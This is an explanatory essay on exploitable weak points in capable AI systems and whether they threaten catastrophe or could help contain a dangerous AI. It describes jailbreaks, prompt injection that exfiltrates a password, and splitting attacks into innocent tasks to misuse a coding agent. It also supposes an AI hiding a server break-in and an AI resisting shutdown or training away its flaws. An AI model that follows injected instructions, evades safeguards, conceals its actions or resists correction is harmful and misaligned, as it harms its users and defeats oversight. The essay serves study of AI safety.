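# Exploitable weak points in powerful AI: a route to catastrophe or a means of containment

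## What it means for a capable AI to have an exploitable weak point

An exploitable weak point in an AI system is an input or situation, rare in normal use, on which an otherwise capable system fails badly and predictably. An exploit is an input or strategy that uses one. Researchers have found weak points in image classifiers, chatbots, simulated robots and game-playing programs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published by the research group FAR AI in 2023, offers the guess that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit every current machine learning system that does anything non-trivial. Some people fear that if very powerful systems are also exploitable, hostile people or other AIs would seize control of them. Others see a means of catching or stopping an AI that has turned dangerous, and others doubt that the weak points would last long enough to matter.

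Weak points have a lot to do with how modern AI systems are trained. Instead of writing rules, developers give a model a great many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its answers fit. Developers hope the model will then also do well on inputs that weren't in its training examples. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, illustrates the limits of this with a classifier trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs. The classifier will probably handle colour pictures, but it cannot recognise a fish. That failure is easy to predict, but people often cannot guess which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model in a way that causes errors.

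### Average case and worst case

A system that gives the right answer on 99.99% of ordinary inputs fails about a hundred times in a million requests, and most users never see a failure. But an adversary who finds a single input on which the system reliably fails can send it again and again, and get a wrong answer every time. The system's average-case performance, on inputs as they normally arrive, is still 99.99%, while its worst-case performance, on the inputs an adversary would choose, is zero. "Robustness", or worst-case robustness, means how well a system does on the adversary's inputs.

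*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) defines f(x) as the probability that a system fails when it starts from situation x. The ordinary failure rate, p = E[f(X)], is the average of f over the situations the system normally encounters. An adversary cares about the maximum of f, because the quickest way to cause a failure is to run the system repeatedly on the x where f is highest. In the example above, p is 0.0001 and the maximum of f is 1. A small p does very little to limit the maximum, because the situations where f is highest may almost never arise on their own.

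Ordinary testing measures only p, and does so poorly when p is small. A tester who tries 1,000 random inputs on the 99.99% system has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and needs around 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing one. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind encountered this problem with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. Of the five agents they trained, the median one fell about once in 110,000 trials from random starting poses, while a guided search needed a median of 33 trials to produce a fall. The search relied on a predictor that had learned from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell often and in related positions. The predictor would have been little help if the finished agent had failed in wholly new ways. In simulated driving, random testing needed 1,000 trials to find a failure and the guided search needed five.

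In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, in a space of 500 dimensions. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a search restricted to points on the spheres still found some. On the inner sphere, which has radius 1, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In so many dimensions, a region can be too small for random sampling to hit and still lie near almost every point on the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for this task, any model that errs on a small fixed share of the inner sphere must have errors near most points on it.

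They also started a simpler network from a perfect solution and kept training it. Errors reappeared within 1,000 steps, even though its average loss kept falling. This kind of training tries to reduce the average loss, so it can make the worst case worse without the usual scores showing it. Weak points were not inevitable even here, since the same network reached a solution with no errors when it had unlimited training data.

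Newer systems show the same gap between testing and searching. *CART* (2026) compares fixed safety tests of language models with an adaptive search that starts from the same test cases. The results differ most where the fixed tests had found a failure rate near zero. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) simulates a wave-based computing device. It reports that, for one group of models, the worst variant found by search was two to five times as far above the average error as the worst of 1,000 random variants. Some of the searches were still finding worse variants when their budget ran out.

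Nobody can simply measure the worst case of a system that does anything complicated, because a complete search would require the right answer for every possible input, which is what the system was supposed to learn. Researchers therefore search close to inputs whose answers they already know, and *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that the result is only a lower bound on the true worst case. A system that no one has broken may be robust, or it may have faced only weak attacks. Similarly, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that chatbots look aligned in ordinary use, meaning that they behave as their developers intend, but that people want them to be aligned in the worst case.

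### The kinds of exploit

An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of such attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes stickers that made a vision system misread road signs and printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. The term comes from work on image classifiers in 2013, though researchers had been fooling spam filters in much the same way since 2004.

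An **adversarial policy** is a way of behaving that exploits a weakness in a system that acts over time, such as a peculiar style of play that leads a game-playing program into positions it mishandles. The superhuman Go program KataGo has lost to one.

A **jailbreak** is user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. It is called "universal" if it works across many kinds of request. One reason jailbreaks exist, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is that a model's general training covers far more ground than its safety training. As a result, the model can interpret some requests that its safety training didn't cover.

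**Prompt injection** is an attack on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. This works because language models are designed to receive data and instructions through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. The victim is often the agent's own user.

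A **planted trigger**, or backdoor, is a weak point that someone puts into a model on purpose, for example by tampering with its training data. That person already knows the trigger and doesn't need to search for it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a face-recognition system that guards a building and lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The system behaves properly in almost all other circumstances, so normal use doesn't reveal the backdoor.

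### Stopping, blundering and steering

An exploiter may want the AI to stop working, to make mistakes, or to pursue a goal that the exploiter chose. CSET's *Hacking AI* makes a similar distinction between attacks that stop a system from functioning and attacks that make it err, and adds a third category for attacks that make it leak secrets. It is usually harder to steer an AI toward a chosen goal than to make it err, and harder to make it err than to stop it from working.

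*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates the upper step well. To enter a secure building by fooling its face recognition, an intruder has to be mistaken for somebody with permission to enter. If the system recognizes 1,000 faces and only ten belong to people with permission, nearly every possible error is useless to the intruder.

The difference should grow with an AI that acts over many steps. Stopping it takes only an output that accomplishes nothing, and making it blunder takes only one bad move at the wrong moment. Hijacking it, which means making it serve the attacker's purpose against the wishes of those it works for, takes a long series of actions that all work in the attacker's favor. The AI must also remain competent under the exploit, since a confused AI would serve the attacker poorly. This matters because, as *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*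 concedes, most adversarial examples so far look like incompetence, with the system misunderstanding something about the world.

The rule that an AI is easier to stop than to steer holds less well for the language-model agents that companies now sell than for Go programs and image classifiers. These agents take instructions in words, so an attacker can describe the task they want done and rely on the agent's skill to do it. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected text that disables a model, wholly or in part, by making it return an empty answer or stop using its search tool. They also describe injected text that steers an email assistant into forwarding private messages to the attacker, which need not take much more work than disabling it.

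### What the exploiter has to work with

According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), discussions of adversarial examples need to specify what the adversary wants, knows and can do. Few claims about robustness mean much without those details. For example, a defence that withstands tiny changes to a photograph does not protect against someone who can submit a different photograph.

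An exploiter with the fullest possible access, which specialists call white-box access, has the model's weights and the details of how the system works. They can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and search for weak points in private for as long as they have the computing power. Developers have this access to their own models, as does anyone who downloads openly published weights or steals weights that the owner kept secret.

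Someone without the weights may still be able to send inputs and see the outputs, which is one form of black-box access. With unlimited queries, this is a strong position. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. But a provider can log queries, cap them or ban the sender. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it might be practical to defend an unreleased system against attackers who get few queries or none. Gray-box access covers the range between black-box access and having the weights, such as when the exploiter knows the design but not the weights.

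Exploiting a model is hardest for someone who has only one attempt, from outside, and can't practice on the target. They have to develop the exploit on another model and hope that it transfers. It often does, because models trained for similar tasks tend to fail in similar places, but transfer isn't guaranteed. This matters for any plan to use weak points for safety. A developer testing a model in the laboratory can find an exploit that takes a thousand attempts to discover, but someone with one attempt at an AI that has already escaped control and changed since it was last examined may not be able to.

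### Whose weak point, and who uses it

It also matters which AI has the weak point. FAR AI's post distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems, which people use to train, check or watch it. For example, when a company trains a chatbot on human feedback, a helper model often learns to predict which answers people would approve of, then scores the chatbot's answers. Training reinforces high-scoring answers, including bad ones that the helper scores highly by mistake. In effect, the training process searches for the helper's weak points, even though nobody intends an attack.

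For that reason, the post rates the risk of exploitation as high wherever a helper's verdict feeds directly into training. It rates the risk as low to medium for helpers that only audit the main system, since the main system gets no direct reward for fooling them. Training can still put some pressure on the main system to fool these helpers if a company responds to a failed audit by adjusting the training and trying again. The post acknowledges that its ratings are subjective.

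One commenter on the post thought the danger was overstated, because people keep supplying feedback during training and can correct the helper's errors as they appear. Poor robustness would then require more data but not cause a disaster. The post's author partly agreed, but replied that the number of corrections might grow exponentially if people had to find and fix most errors one at a time, and that a system rewarded for bad behaviour in the meantime might learn to hide it better. How much a fragile helper matters therefore depends on whether people can correct its errors fast enough during training.

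A fooled helper is the more worrying case for FAR AI, because it can let a main system with bad aims pass as safe. A main system with good aims but exploitable weak points need not be dangerous unless someone exploits them. Hostile people are the obvious candidates, and the post names nation states among them. Other AI systems might also exploit weak points, whether a misaligned AI already at large or a main system targeting its own helper. The people responsible for the AI might do so too, to test it, catch it in a lie or shut it down.

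A comment under the post raised this last possibility, calling adversarial examples a weapon that people can use for good against AIs. The author agreed that weak points in a main system can be desirable, though in helpers they usually are not, but added that bad actors, human or AI, could exploit the same system. An input that makes an AI freeze will work for a saboteur who wants to disable it as well as for an operator who needs to halt it. The question is therefore whether the weak points of a very capable AI would be more useful to the people responsible for it or to everyone they would want to keep away from it.

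## The case that a hijacked AI could cause a catastrophe

An AI that wants exactly what its owners want can still do great damage if someone else can trick it. Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR AI raise this worry in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Most of their post is about fragile helper systems, but they also ask what would happen if people somehow built a highly capable AI with good intentions and nobody could ever stop attackers from exploiting it.

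### What counts as solving the problem

Gleave and colleagues set a low bar for robustness. They consider it solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers can still cause considerable smaller losses. It would count as solved even if attackers could permanently trick AIs into handing over 10% more in a trade. Attackers could even divert most of an AI's resources for a while, as long as the damage wasn't permanent and they eventually ran out of such tricks.

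Under this definition, a 35% chance that nobody ever solves robustness is a 35% chance that practical routes to catastrophe stay open, which is different from the chance that someone uses one. The problem also counts as already solved if weak points will always exist but will never let anyone do more than embarrass an AI's owner.

The post gives a subjective probability of 20% that people will clear this bar before transformative AI arrives, 45% that they will do so afterwards and 35% that they never will. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The last two probabilities add up to an 80% chance that the first transformative systems will be open to catastrophic exploits.

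The 20% estimate reflects the hope that someone has a flash of insight, or that robustness improves gradually as AI becomes more capable. Current systems may be easy to fool because they are less intelligent than they look. If so, an AI competent enough to transform the economy would no longer have this problem. Gleave and colleagues find this plausible, but mainly if transformative AI is decades away, because the previous ten years of research on defences had achieved little. By the same reasoning, anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years should give an estimate below 20%, unless robustness has improved much faster since 2023 than it did before.

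The 45% depends on how much transformative AI would help defenders. Once a large share of the world's income relied on vulnerable AI, spending on robustness could match all current spending on information security, or even a country's defence budget, and AI could do some of the research. Attackers would have the same AI, so defenders would also need some other advantage. The post cites cryptography as a precedent. Codebreakers kept pace with codemakers for many decades, and the Data Encryption Standard, from 1975, was broken in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, was still secure in practice when the post appeared. Robustness might likewise have a solution that is hard to find but extremely hard to break.

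There would still be a dangerous period first, when AIs were capable enough to be worth attacking but not yet robust, which the post compares to a childhood. Gleave and colleagues think developers could protect a young AI from outsiders by letting only a short list of people use it or, if necessary, by training it on a network with no internet connection. That seems right for an AI in training, but it helps much less with one that companies already sell, because an agent that has to read web pages and answer email can't work in isolation.

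### If nobody ever solves it

Better machine learning tends to help attackers as well as defenders, so the balance between them may not change. An AI built in 2040 would probably resist an attack from 2020 but might well be vulnerable to one from 2039. Human intelligence doesn't guarantee robustness either. Humans evolved among other humans who were trying to manipulate them, yet cults have persuaded people to give up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives. Perfect robustness is possible in tic-tac-toe, where a program can search every line of play, and something close to it may be possible in poker. It is much harder in the open world. The most promising approach there may be for an AI to notice that someone is exploiting it and learn to stop them, though learning from attackers also gives them some influence over its training.

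Suppose a well-meaning and very capable AI has weak points that it can't get rid of. In its post, FAR AI expects nation states, and perhaps a misaligned AI already at large, to try to attack it. The nation states may use AIs of their own to find exploits. The target's good intentions offer little protection, because an attacker could get it to act against the interests of the people it serves without changing its goals.

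Without a technical defence, countries and companies would look for another way to protect themselves, most obviously by threatening retaliation. Gleave and colleagues compare this to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. They think a similar fear already restrains governments in cyberspace. A state that crippled another country's computers would risk cyberattacks, diplomatic punishment or even military force in response. It therefore has good reason to stick to espionage, which is less likely to provoke retaliation, or to narrowly targeted operations such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

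Retaliation, however, only deters an attacker who expects to be identified. Few states have nuclear weapons, and a missile's launch site usually shows who fired it. But many people could be responsible for an attack on computers, and it's hard to tell who was. A country might get away with an attack, or think it could, or it might retaliate against the wrong country. The post therefore concludes that this kind of peace is unstable.

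The post considers two more stable arrangements. AIs and the people they work for might reach an agreement like an arms control treaty, since most of them would lose from a conflict. AIs might even be able to modify themselves so that they provably can't attack other signatories, which humans cannot do, but the other signatories would need a way to check the change. Alternatively, one AI might get so far ahead that weaker attackers could no longer threaten it. Several powers might build such an AI jointly rather than race for it, and the post cites the Baruch Plan, which would have given the United Nations a permanent monopoly on nuclear technology. The post accepts that concentrating power to such an extraordinary degree has its own risks, but suggests that it might be preferable to constant conflict between AIs.

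If neither arrangement came about, AIs might exploit each other repeatedly. Even then, according to the post, most of the damage might be transfers of wealth, which destroy less than a war does.

This argument needs more support for the step from exploiting an AI's weak points to controlling it, since AIs other than language models are usually easier to stop or confuse than to steer. If attackers could only confuse very capable AIs, the result would be closer to sabotage than conquest. Sabotage could still be catastrophic if an AI was running something like a power grid or an early-warning system for missiles, because people can die when such a system stops working. In other settings, a hijacker would need to control the AI to cause a catastrophe.

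### Misuse by the AI's own users

Some attackers can open an account like any other customer and jailbreak the model, without needing access to anyone else's AI. People who worry about catastrophic misuse point out that AI could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, and that refusals tend to fail when someone searches hard enough for a jailbreak. In 2023, undergraduates in Kevin Esvelt's class at MIT tried this, and within an hour chatbots had suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and given advice on obtaining them. Those models lacked key information about making a weapon and may have been no more useful than a textbook or a search engine, so the worry was mainly about later models.

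A jailbreak gives a user the model's knowledge and skill, whereas a hijack gives an outsider the access that someone else has granted the AI. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), also from FAR AI, describes both dangers. Assistants with access to email, shared files and other confidential data could leak that data or take malicious actions if someone exploited them. Other models may be dangerous even without special access, because of what they know how to do.

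A company can guard against misuse by checking its users' identities, banning those who look dangerous and reporting them to the police, but in a hijacking the user is usually the victim. Robustness only prevents misuse while the most dangerous models stay on their developers' servers, because someone who has a model's weights can train its refusals away. It still helps against hijacking when equally capable models are free to download. A hijacker may already have an excellent model, but still needs the victim's passwords and permissions, which a downloaded model doesn't provide.

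Companies may be able to prevent the worst misuse without making their models very robust. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* argues that this is much easier than achieving very high robustness. Would-be bioterrorists with limited expertise would probably need help with many different steps, perhaps hundreds of answers, and the company only has to catch them before they finish. It could remove hazardous biology from its main model, offer a separate biology model to users who verify their identity, and have monitors pass the most suspicious requests to human reviewers. Cybercrime is easier to manage in one respect, because a single answer to a hacker rarely does much harm. The danger is that AI makes it easy to launch thousands of attacks, so a company could miss some requests and still prevent most of the damage.

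Even if monitors flag a dangerous request only 5% of the time, an attacker who needs 100 such requests has a 99.4% chance of setting off at least one alarm, provided that each request has an independent chance of being flagged. A weak point would remove this protection, because an attacker who found a wording that the monitors missed could use it every time. It is therefore important to keep attackers from practising, for example by banning them before they can tell which of their attempts got through.

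Having people review every request would cost too much. At 15 seconds per request, a reviewer earning $5 an hour would cost $6.25 for a customer who sent 300 requests a month, nearly a third of a $20 monthly subscription. Companies therefore have to rely mostly on automated monitors, which may have weak points of their own. Redwood Research also concedes that its approach does nothing about models that anyone can download.

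In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that attackers had misused Claude in an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's operators picked about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and built a system that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack them. To get around the model's training, they split the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was working for a security firm testing defences. Claude then explored the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit flaws in them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers got into a small number of the targets.

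Claude mostly contributed labour, at a speed no human team could match. It sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its work. The operators were after information. To cause a catastrophe, someone who wanted one would have had to use the same methods to break into systems whose failure can kill people. Anthropic noticed the campaign and banned the accounts, much as Redwood Research would hope, but by then the operators had broken into some of their targets, which is a partial success for espionage. If they had aimed to destroy something, the ban might have come too late.

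Attackers don't always need to jailbreak an AI. In August 2026 Boltz, a bitcoin swap service, suspended its swaps indefinitely because attackers were using AI to find flaws faster than it could fix them, according to the OECD's *Boltz Suspends Bitcoin Swap Services After AI-Assisted Cyber Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. Users' money stayed safe. If the attackers were free to direct their AI as they liked, a more robust model would have made no difference.

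### Hijacking by an outsider

An attacker can turn an assistant against its user just by writing instructions on a web page and waiting. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that begins when someone pastes a link into ChatGPT. ChatGPT opens the page and follows instructions there to open a second web address with a password embedded in it. Whoever runs the second site can then read the password. The attacker gets only what the assistant can reach, so an exploit like this one could cause a catastrophe only if the assistant had access to something far more dangerous than a password.

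The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, involved much more money, and AI's role in it was less obvious. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how they did it, drawing on Binance's own report. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers had learned what the engineer and his colleagues did. In September they contacted another engineer through a job-hunting site, interviewed him for a job at a company that didn't exist, and had him download an "assignment" to his work computer. The assignment contained malware that his security software didn't detect.

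On 20 October, the hackers used the second engineer's computer to get into one of Binance's internal AI tools, which they then used to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. Nine days later they logged on to one of those computers, used credentials from the other, and ran a script against the service that authorises transfers. They took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, then moved on to other currencies.

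People did almost everything else, including inventing the company, holding the interviews, stealing the credentials and launching the final attack. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that no other step required a model. It struck Segal as new that the hackers had used their victim's AI, when most experts had been asking what hackers might do with their own.

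This was a hijacking, because thieves used the tool against the company that owned it. But they may not have exploited a weak point in a model. They reached the tool through an employee's compromised computer, and may not have needed any clever input. If the tool was allowed to act on colleagues' machines whenever an engineer asked, even a perfectly robust model might have obeyed a request that seemed to come from an engineer. Binance later rebuilt both the tool and the controls on who could use it. The theft is good evidence that attackers will use whatever authority a company gives its AI, but weak evidence that they can trick a very capable model.

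After hijacking the tool, the hackers still needed a stolen credential and more than a week to get to the money. An AI that could authorise transfers by itself would have made both unnecessary. To cause a catastrophe, a hijacked AI would also have to control something that money couldn't replace.

The theft also tests FAR AI's claim that deterrence is unreliable mainly because attacks are hard to attribute. This one was attributed quickly. A private firm that traces cryptocurrency pointed to North Korea within a day, according to Scripps News' *North Korean hackers suspected in record $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* (2026), and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea the day after that, as Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denied it. Binance had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, so the prospect of blame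 was evidently not much of a deterrent. A government already under heavy sanctions has little to lose from another accusation of theft. The case therefore supports FAR AI's conclusion, but for a different reason. However, a state that doesn't mind being blamed for a theft might still fear the response to an attack that killed thousands of people.

### Would the damage stay limited?

Sceptics can fairly reply that all of this resembles ordinary crime and espionage, which societies survive. Much of the damage to Binance was reversible. Tether and Circle, which issue digital tokens pegged to the dollar, froze over $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm (Chowdhary, *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, 2026). By 3 November, the total frozen or intercepted had reached about $2.85 billion, and Binance has promised to cover all its customers' losses (Constantin, *Binance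 says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). By Binance's count, 98% of the affected tokens were back in place two days after the theft (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026).

FAR AI's definition supports the sceptics' view here. A theft that costs one company billions but leaves its customers with their money is the kind of limited loss that Gleave and colleagues are prepared to tolerate. It also closely resembles their more hopeful picture of conflict between AIs, in which most of the harm is a transfer of wealth. But a transfer can do harm later. More than half of the money was still missing on 3 November, and US officials say stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of funds for North Korea's weapons programmes.

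The recovery also owed little to the robustness of Binance's AI. Customers will get their money back because Binance can afford to repay them, and other companies could freeze some of the tokens. Nobody could halt a spreading virus that way. Even for a theft of money, the response was slow. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose title gives the amount in Singapore dollars, reports that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Suspending withdrawals hadn't stopped the thieves, and Binance had to work out new procedures for revoking the permissions they were using.

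A hijacking would be harder to contain if the same exploit worked in many places at once. The hackers spent five months approaching Binance's engineers one by one, and most of what they learned would be useless against another company. But if thousands of companies ran copies of one model, a single input that reliably hijacked it might work on every copy with similar permissions. The attacker could then prepare in private and strike everywhere on the same day. Thousands of AIs misbehaving together would be hard to miss, though, and the developer could change or withdraw the model for everyone. That would limit the damage from a slow theft, but it would help much less against an irreversible attack that took four minutes.

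## The case that weak points give people a hold over dangerous AI

If people lose control of an AI that plans, persuades and hacks better than they do, they can't expect to outwit it. A weak point would give them another way to fight it. They would need less from it than a hijacker does, since making the AI stop, blunder or reveal itself may be enough. Developers who still had the AI's weights, or those of an earlier version, could practise the attack on a copy first.

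A commenter on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* saw adversarial examples as a weapon for good and warned that if researchers solved robustness, AIs could use the solution to harden themselves.

### Confessions, camouflage and secret flaws

The most practical use is probably getting an AI to reveal what it has done. The commenter imagined an AI that has already broken into a server and is hiding it, while its developers try to jailbreak it into confessing. An AI that has to deal with people can't avoid such tests by staying silent. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one confession. The commenter specified secrets that people can verify, which is important because a jailbroken model may also make things up. Developers can inspect a server for signs of a break-in, but would find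 it much harder to check a confession about the AI's long-term plans. They would also need to question a copy that knows about the break-in.

People might also use weak points to confuse hostile machines. The commenter mentioned fighting robot armies with adversarial examples, but thought this sounded implausible. Camouflage is a more realistic version of the idea. People already use vision models to choose military targets, so the commenter guessed that active militaries should consider camouflage patterns that fool several vision systems at once. Soldiers may not know which system the enemy has, so a pattern that fools only one may not protect them.

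The commenter's ideal was an AI that resists most kinds of attack but still fails in a few edge cases, preferably secret ones. Ordinary attackers would find it hard to hijack, but its developers could still stop it. The post's author suggested that cryptography might make such planted triggers very hard to find for anyone who didn't know how they were made.

Even so, the commenter guessed that solving robustness would do more good than harm, and doubted that weak points would do much to make an AI aligned. People would need exploits most once AIs had started to train themselves without permission, and by then an AI might be able to train its weak points away. The post's author thought exploits could still be useful before then, as an early warning.

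### Casper's Achilles heels

A weak point in how an AI makes decisions would be more useful for containment, since better vision or a better grasp of language wouldn't remove it. Stephen Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, looks for such weak points in the paradoxes that philosophers use to test theories of rational choice. He reasons that a paradox that stumps people might also stump a very capable AI.

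Casper's "Achilles heel hypothesis" is that an agent can be highly successful at pursuing its goals and still make obviously bad decisions when someone sets up the right situation. Even a superintelligent AI might have such a flaw permanently. An Achilles heel has to be implantable, meaning developers can introduce it through design or training, and stable, meaning it stays in the system over time. It also has to be impairing, meaning it causes failures in unusual situations, and subtle, meaning it does little or no harm in ordinary ones. Any weak point is more or less impairing and subtle by definition. Containment depends on the flaw being implantable and stable, because people have to get it into the AI and it has to still be there when they need it.

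Critics could refute the hypothesis by showing that AIs with at least human-level general intelligence could rarely or never be built with failings like these. That would be hard to show, because Casper claims only that such flaws are possible. He surveys nine candidates and describes conditions under which an AI would have them, but he doesn't test any on a trained system.

### A bet that loses every time

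One of Casper's examples involves causal decision theory, which recommends the action that will cause the best results on average. An agent that follows it assumes its choice can't affect anything already settled, such as the contents of a closed box. That assumption is sensible in nearly all situations, but it goes wrong against someone who can predict the agent.

In Casper's game, a predictor with access to the agent's source code works out whether the agent will choose box A or box B. It makes the box it expects the agent to choose cost $1 and puts $3 in the other. The agent then decides whether to play and which box to take.

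Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability p that the predictor expected it to choose A. On average, box A is worth −1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 4p dollars to the agent, and box B is worth 4p − 1. These add up to $2 whatever p is, so at least one box always seems worth $1 or more. If p is 0.5, both boxes seem worth $1, and if p is 0.9, box B seems worth $2.60. The agent therefore expects to make at least $100 over 100 rounds. But the predictor is right every time, so the agent loses $1 each round, or $100 in total.

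The agent's mistake is to hold p fixed while it decides. If it chooses B because the predictor probably expected A, the predictor has foreseen that too. Evidential decision theory, the main rival, recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. An agent that follows it would realise that any box it chooses will contain −$1, and would refuse to play. Casper also lists weaknesses of evidential decision theory.

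The game is a variant of one in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). In the original, each box costs $1 and contains $3 unless the seller predicted that the buyer would take it. If the seller is right 75% of the time, a causal decision theorist expects to make at least 50 cents but loses 25 cents on average. The seller profits if she is right more than two-thirds of the time, whereas the predictor in Casper's version must be right more than three-quarters of the time.

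Some philosophers had argued that decision problems involving predictors are too rare to count much against causal decision theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that anyone who can profit from such a problem has an incentive to create it. The bet is interesting for containment because people might also be able to set it up on purpose, with computing power or access to machines as the stake instead of dollars. If they still had a copy of the AI and could run it, they might be able to predict its choice well.

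But a capable AI would have several ways out. It could decide by flipping a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee. The predictor would then be right only half the time, and the AI really would make $1 a round in Casper's game. The predictor could respond by leaving both boxes empty, but only if it recognised in advance that the AI would flip a coin. A predictor that relies on a simulated copy of the AI also needs the copy to behave like the original. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out, for a related puzzle, that a player who acts differently in the simulation and in reality makes the predictor inaccurate. It leaves open whether anyone could really set up an offer like Oesterheld and Conitzer's.

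An AI might also foresee the exploitation. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses a version in which the buyer can first pay 20 cents to avoid the offer. A causal decision theorist who expects to buy a box later and lose 25 cents on average has reason to pay. Paying is still irrational, since the buyer could refuse both boxes for free. But it limits how much people can extract, and an AI that will pay to avoid its own future mistake would presumably also pay to correct it.

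Training can create or remove this flaw. Casper argues that an agent moves towards evidential decision theory if it learns only from what actually happened, and towards causal decision theory if it also learns from what would have happened if it had acted differently. In the box game, an agent that learned only from its winnings would see a loss every time and eventually stop playing. One that also learned what was in the other box would see $3 there every time, and might keep believing that it had merely chosen badly. Developers could in principle plant the flaw by training an AI on what it would have won by choosing differently, but the flaw might not survive many rounds if the AI kept learning from its actual losses.

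### Which weaknesses could contain an AI

Casper thinks three of his nine candidate Achilles heels could help contain an AI. The first is corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets people switch it off or change its goals, and doesn't try to prevent or cause this, either by itself or through other systems. Casper counts corrigibility as an Achilles heel because being switched off is usually a bad outcome by the AI's own goals. Researchers have proposed several ways to make an AI corrigible, but all have gaps. For example, an AI that is unsure what its goals should be, and is trying to learn them from people, has a reason to accept being switched off. But that reason weakens if it thinks the person at the switch is making a mistake.

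A second candidate is an AI's belief that it is living in a simulation. An AI that expects its simulators to switch it off for misbehaving has a reason to behave, even if nobody in the real world could stop it. Developers might encourage this belief by simulating many early AIs before running one for real, and by telling the AI about this. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* proposes a similar idea, "AI Easter eggs", which are messages meant to make an AI suspect that it is in a simulation that tests its benevolence.

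How well this works depends on what the AI wants. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, where rebelling would get it nothing. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, and rebelling in the real world would produce a million times as many as cooperating, even a 1% chance of being in the real world makes rebelling worth 10,000 times as much as cooperating. But if there is a limit to how satisfied it can be, and cooperating gets it 95% of the way to that limit, rebelling is worth at most 1% of the maximum. Casper, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, therefore prefers goals that an AI can nearly satisfy. He also warns that the AI's belief that it is in a simulation may fade if no simulator ever intervenes, and that the AI might discount the belief after realising that people had encouraged it as a means of containment.

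The third candidate relies on Löb's theorem, a result about logical systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. Suppose that whenever an AI finds a proof that it will take an action, it takes that action, and that it can prove this about itself. Let X be "the AI will shut down". The AI can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", so by the theorem it can also prove X, and it shuts down. The same argument works for any other action, including taking $5 when $10 is on offer.

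An AI can avoid this trap by being willing to defy a proof about its own behaviour, but it may then fall into another. In one example, a troll can read the AI's reasoning and will blow up a bridge if the AI crosses without believing that crossing is worthwhile. An AI that uses a certain strictly logical method to predict what would happen if it crossed will conclude that the bridge would blow up, and will refuse to cross. It will refuse even if it started out thinking that the chance of an explosion was one in 10,000 and that the explosion would do it almost no harm. Someone who could play the troll could therefore keep the AI from taking particular actions.

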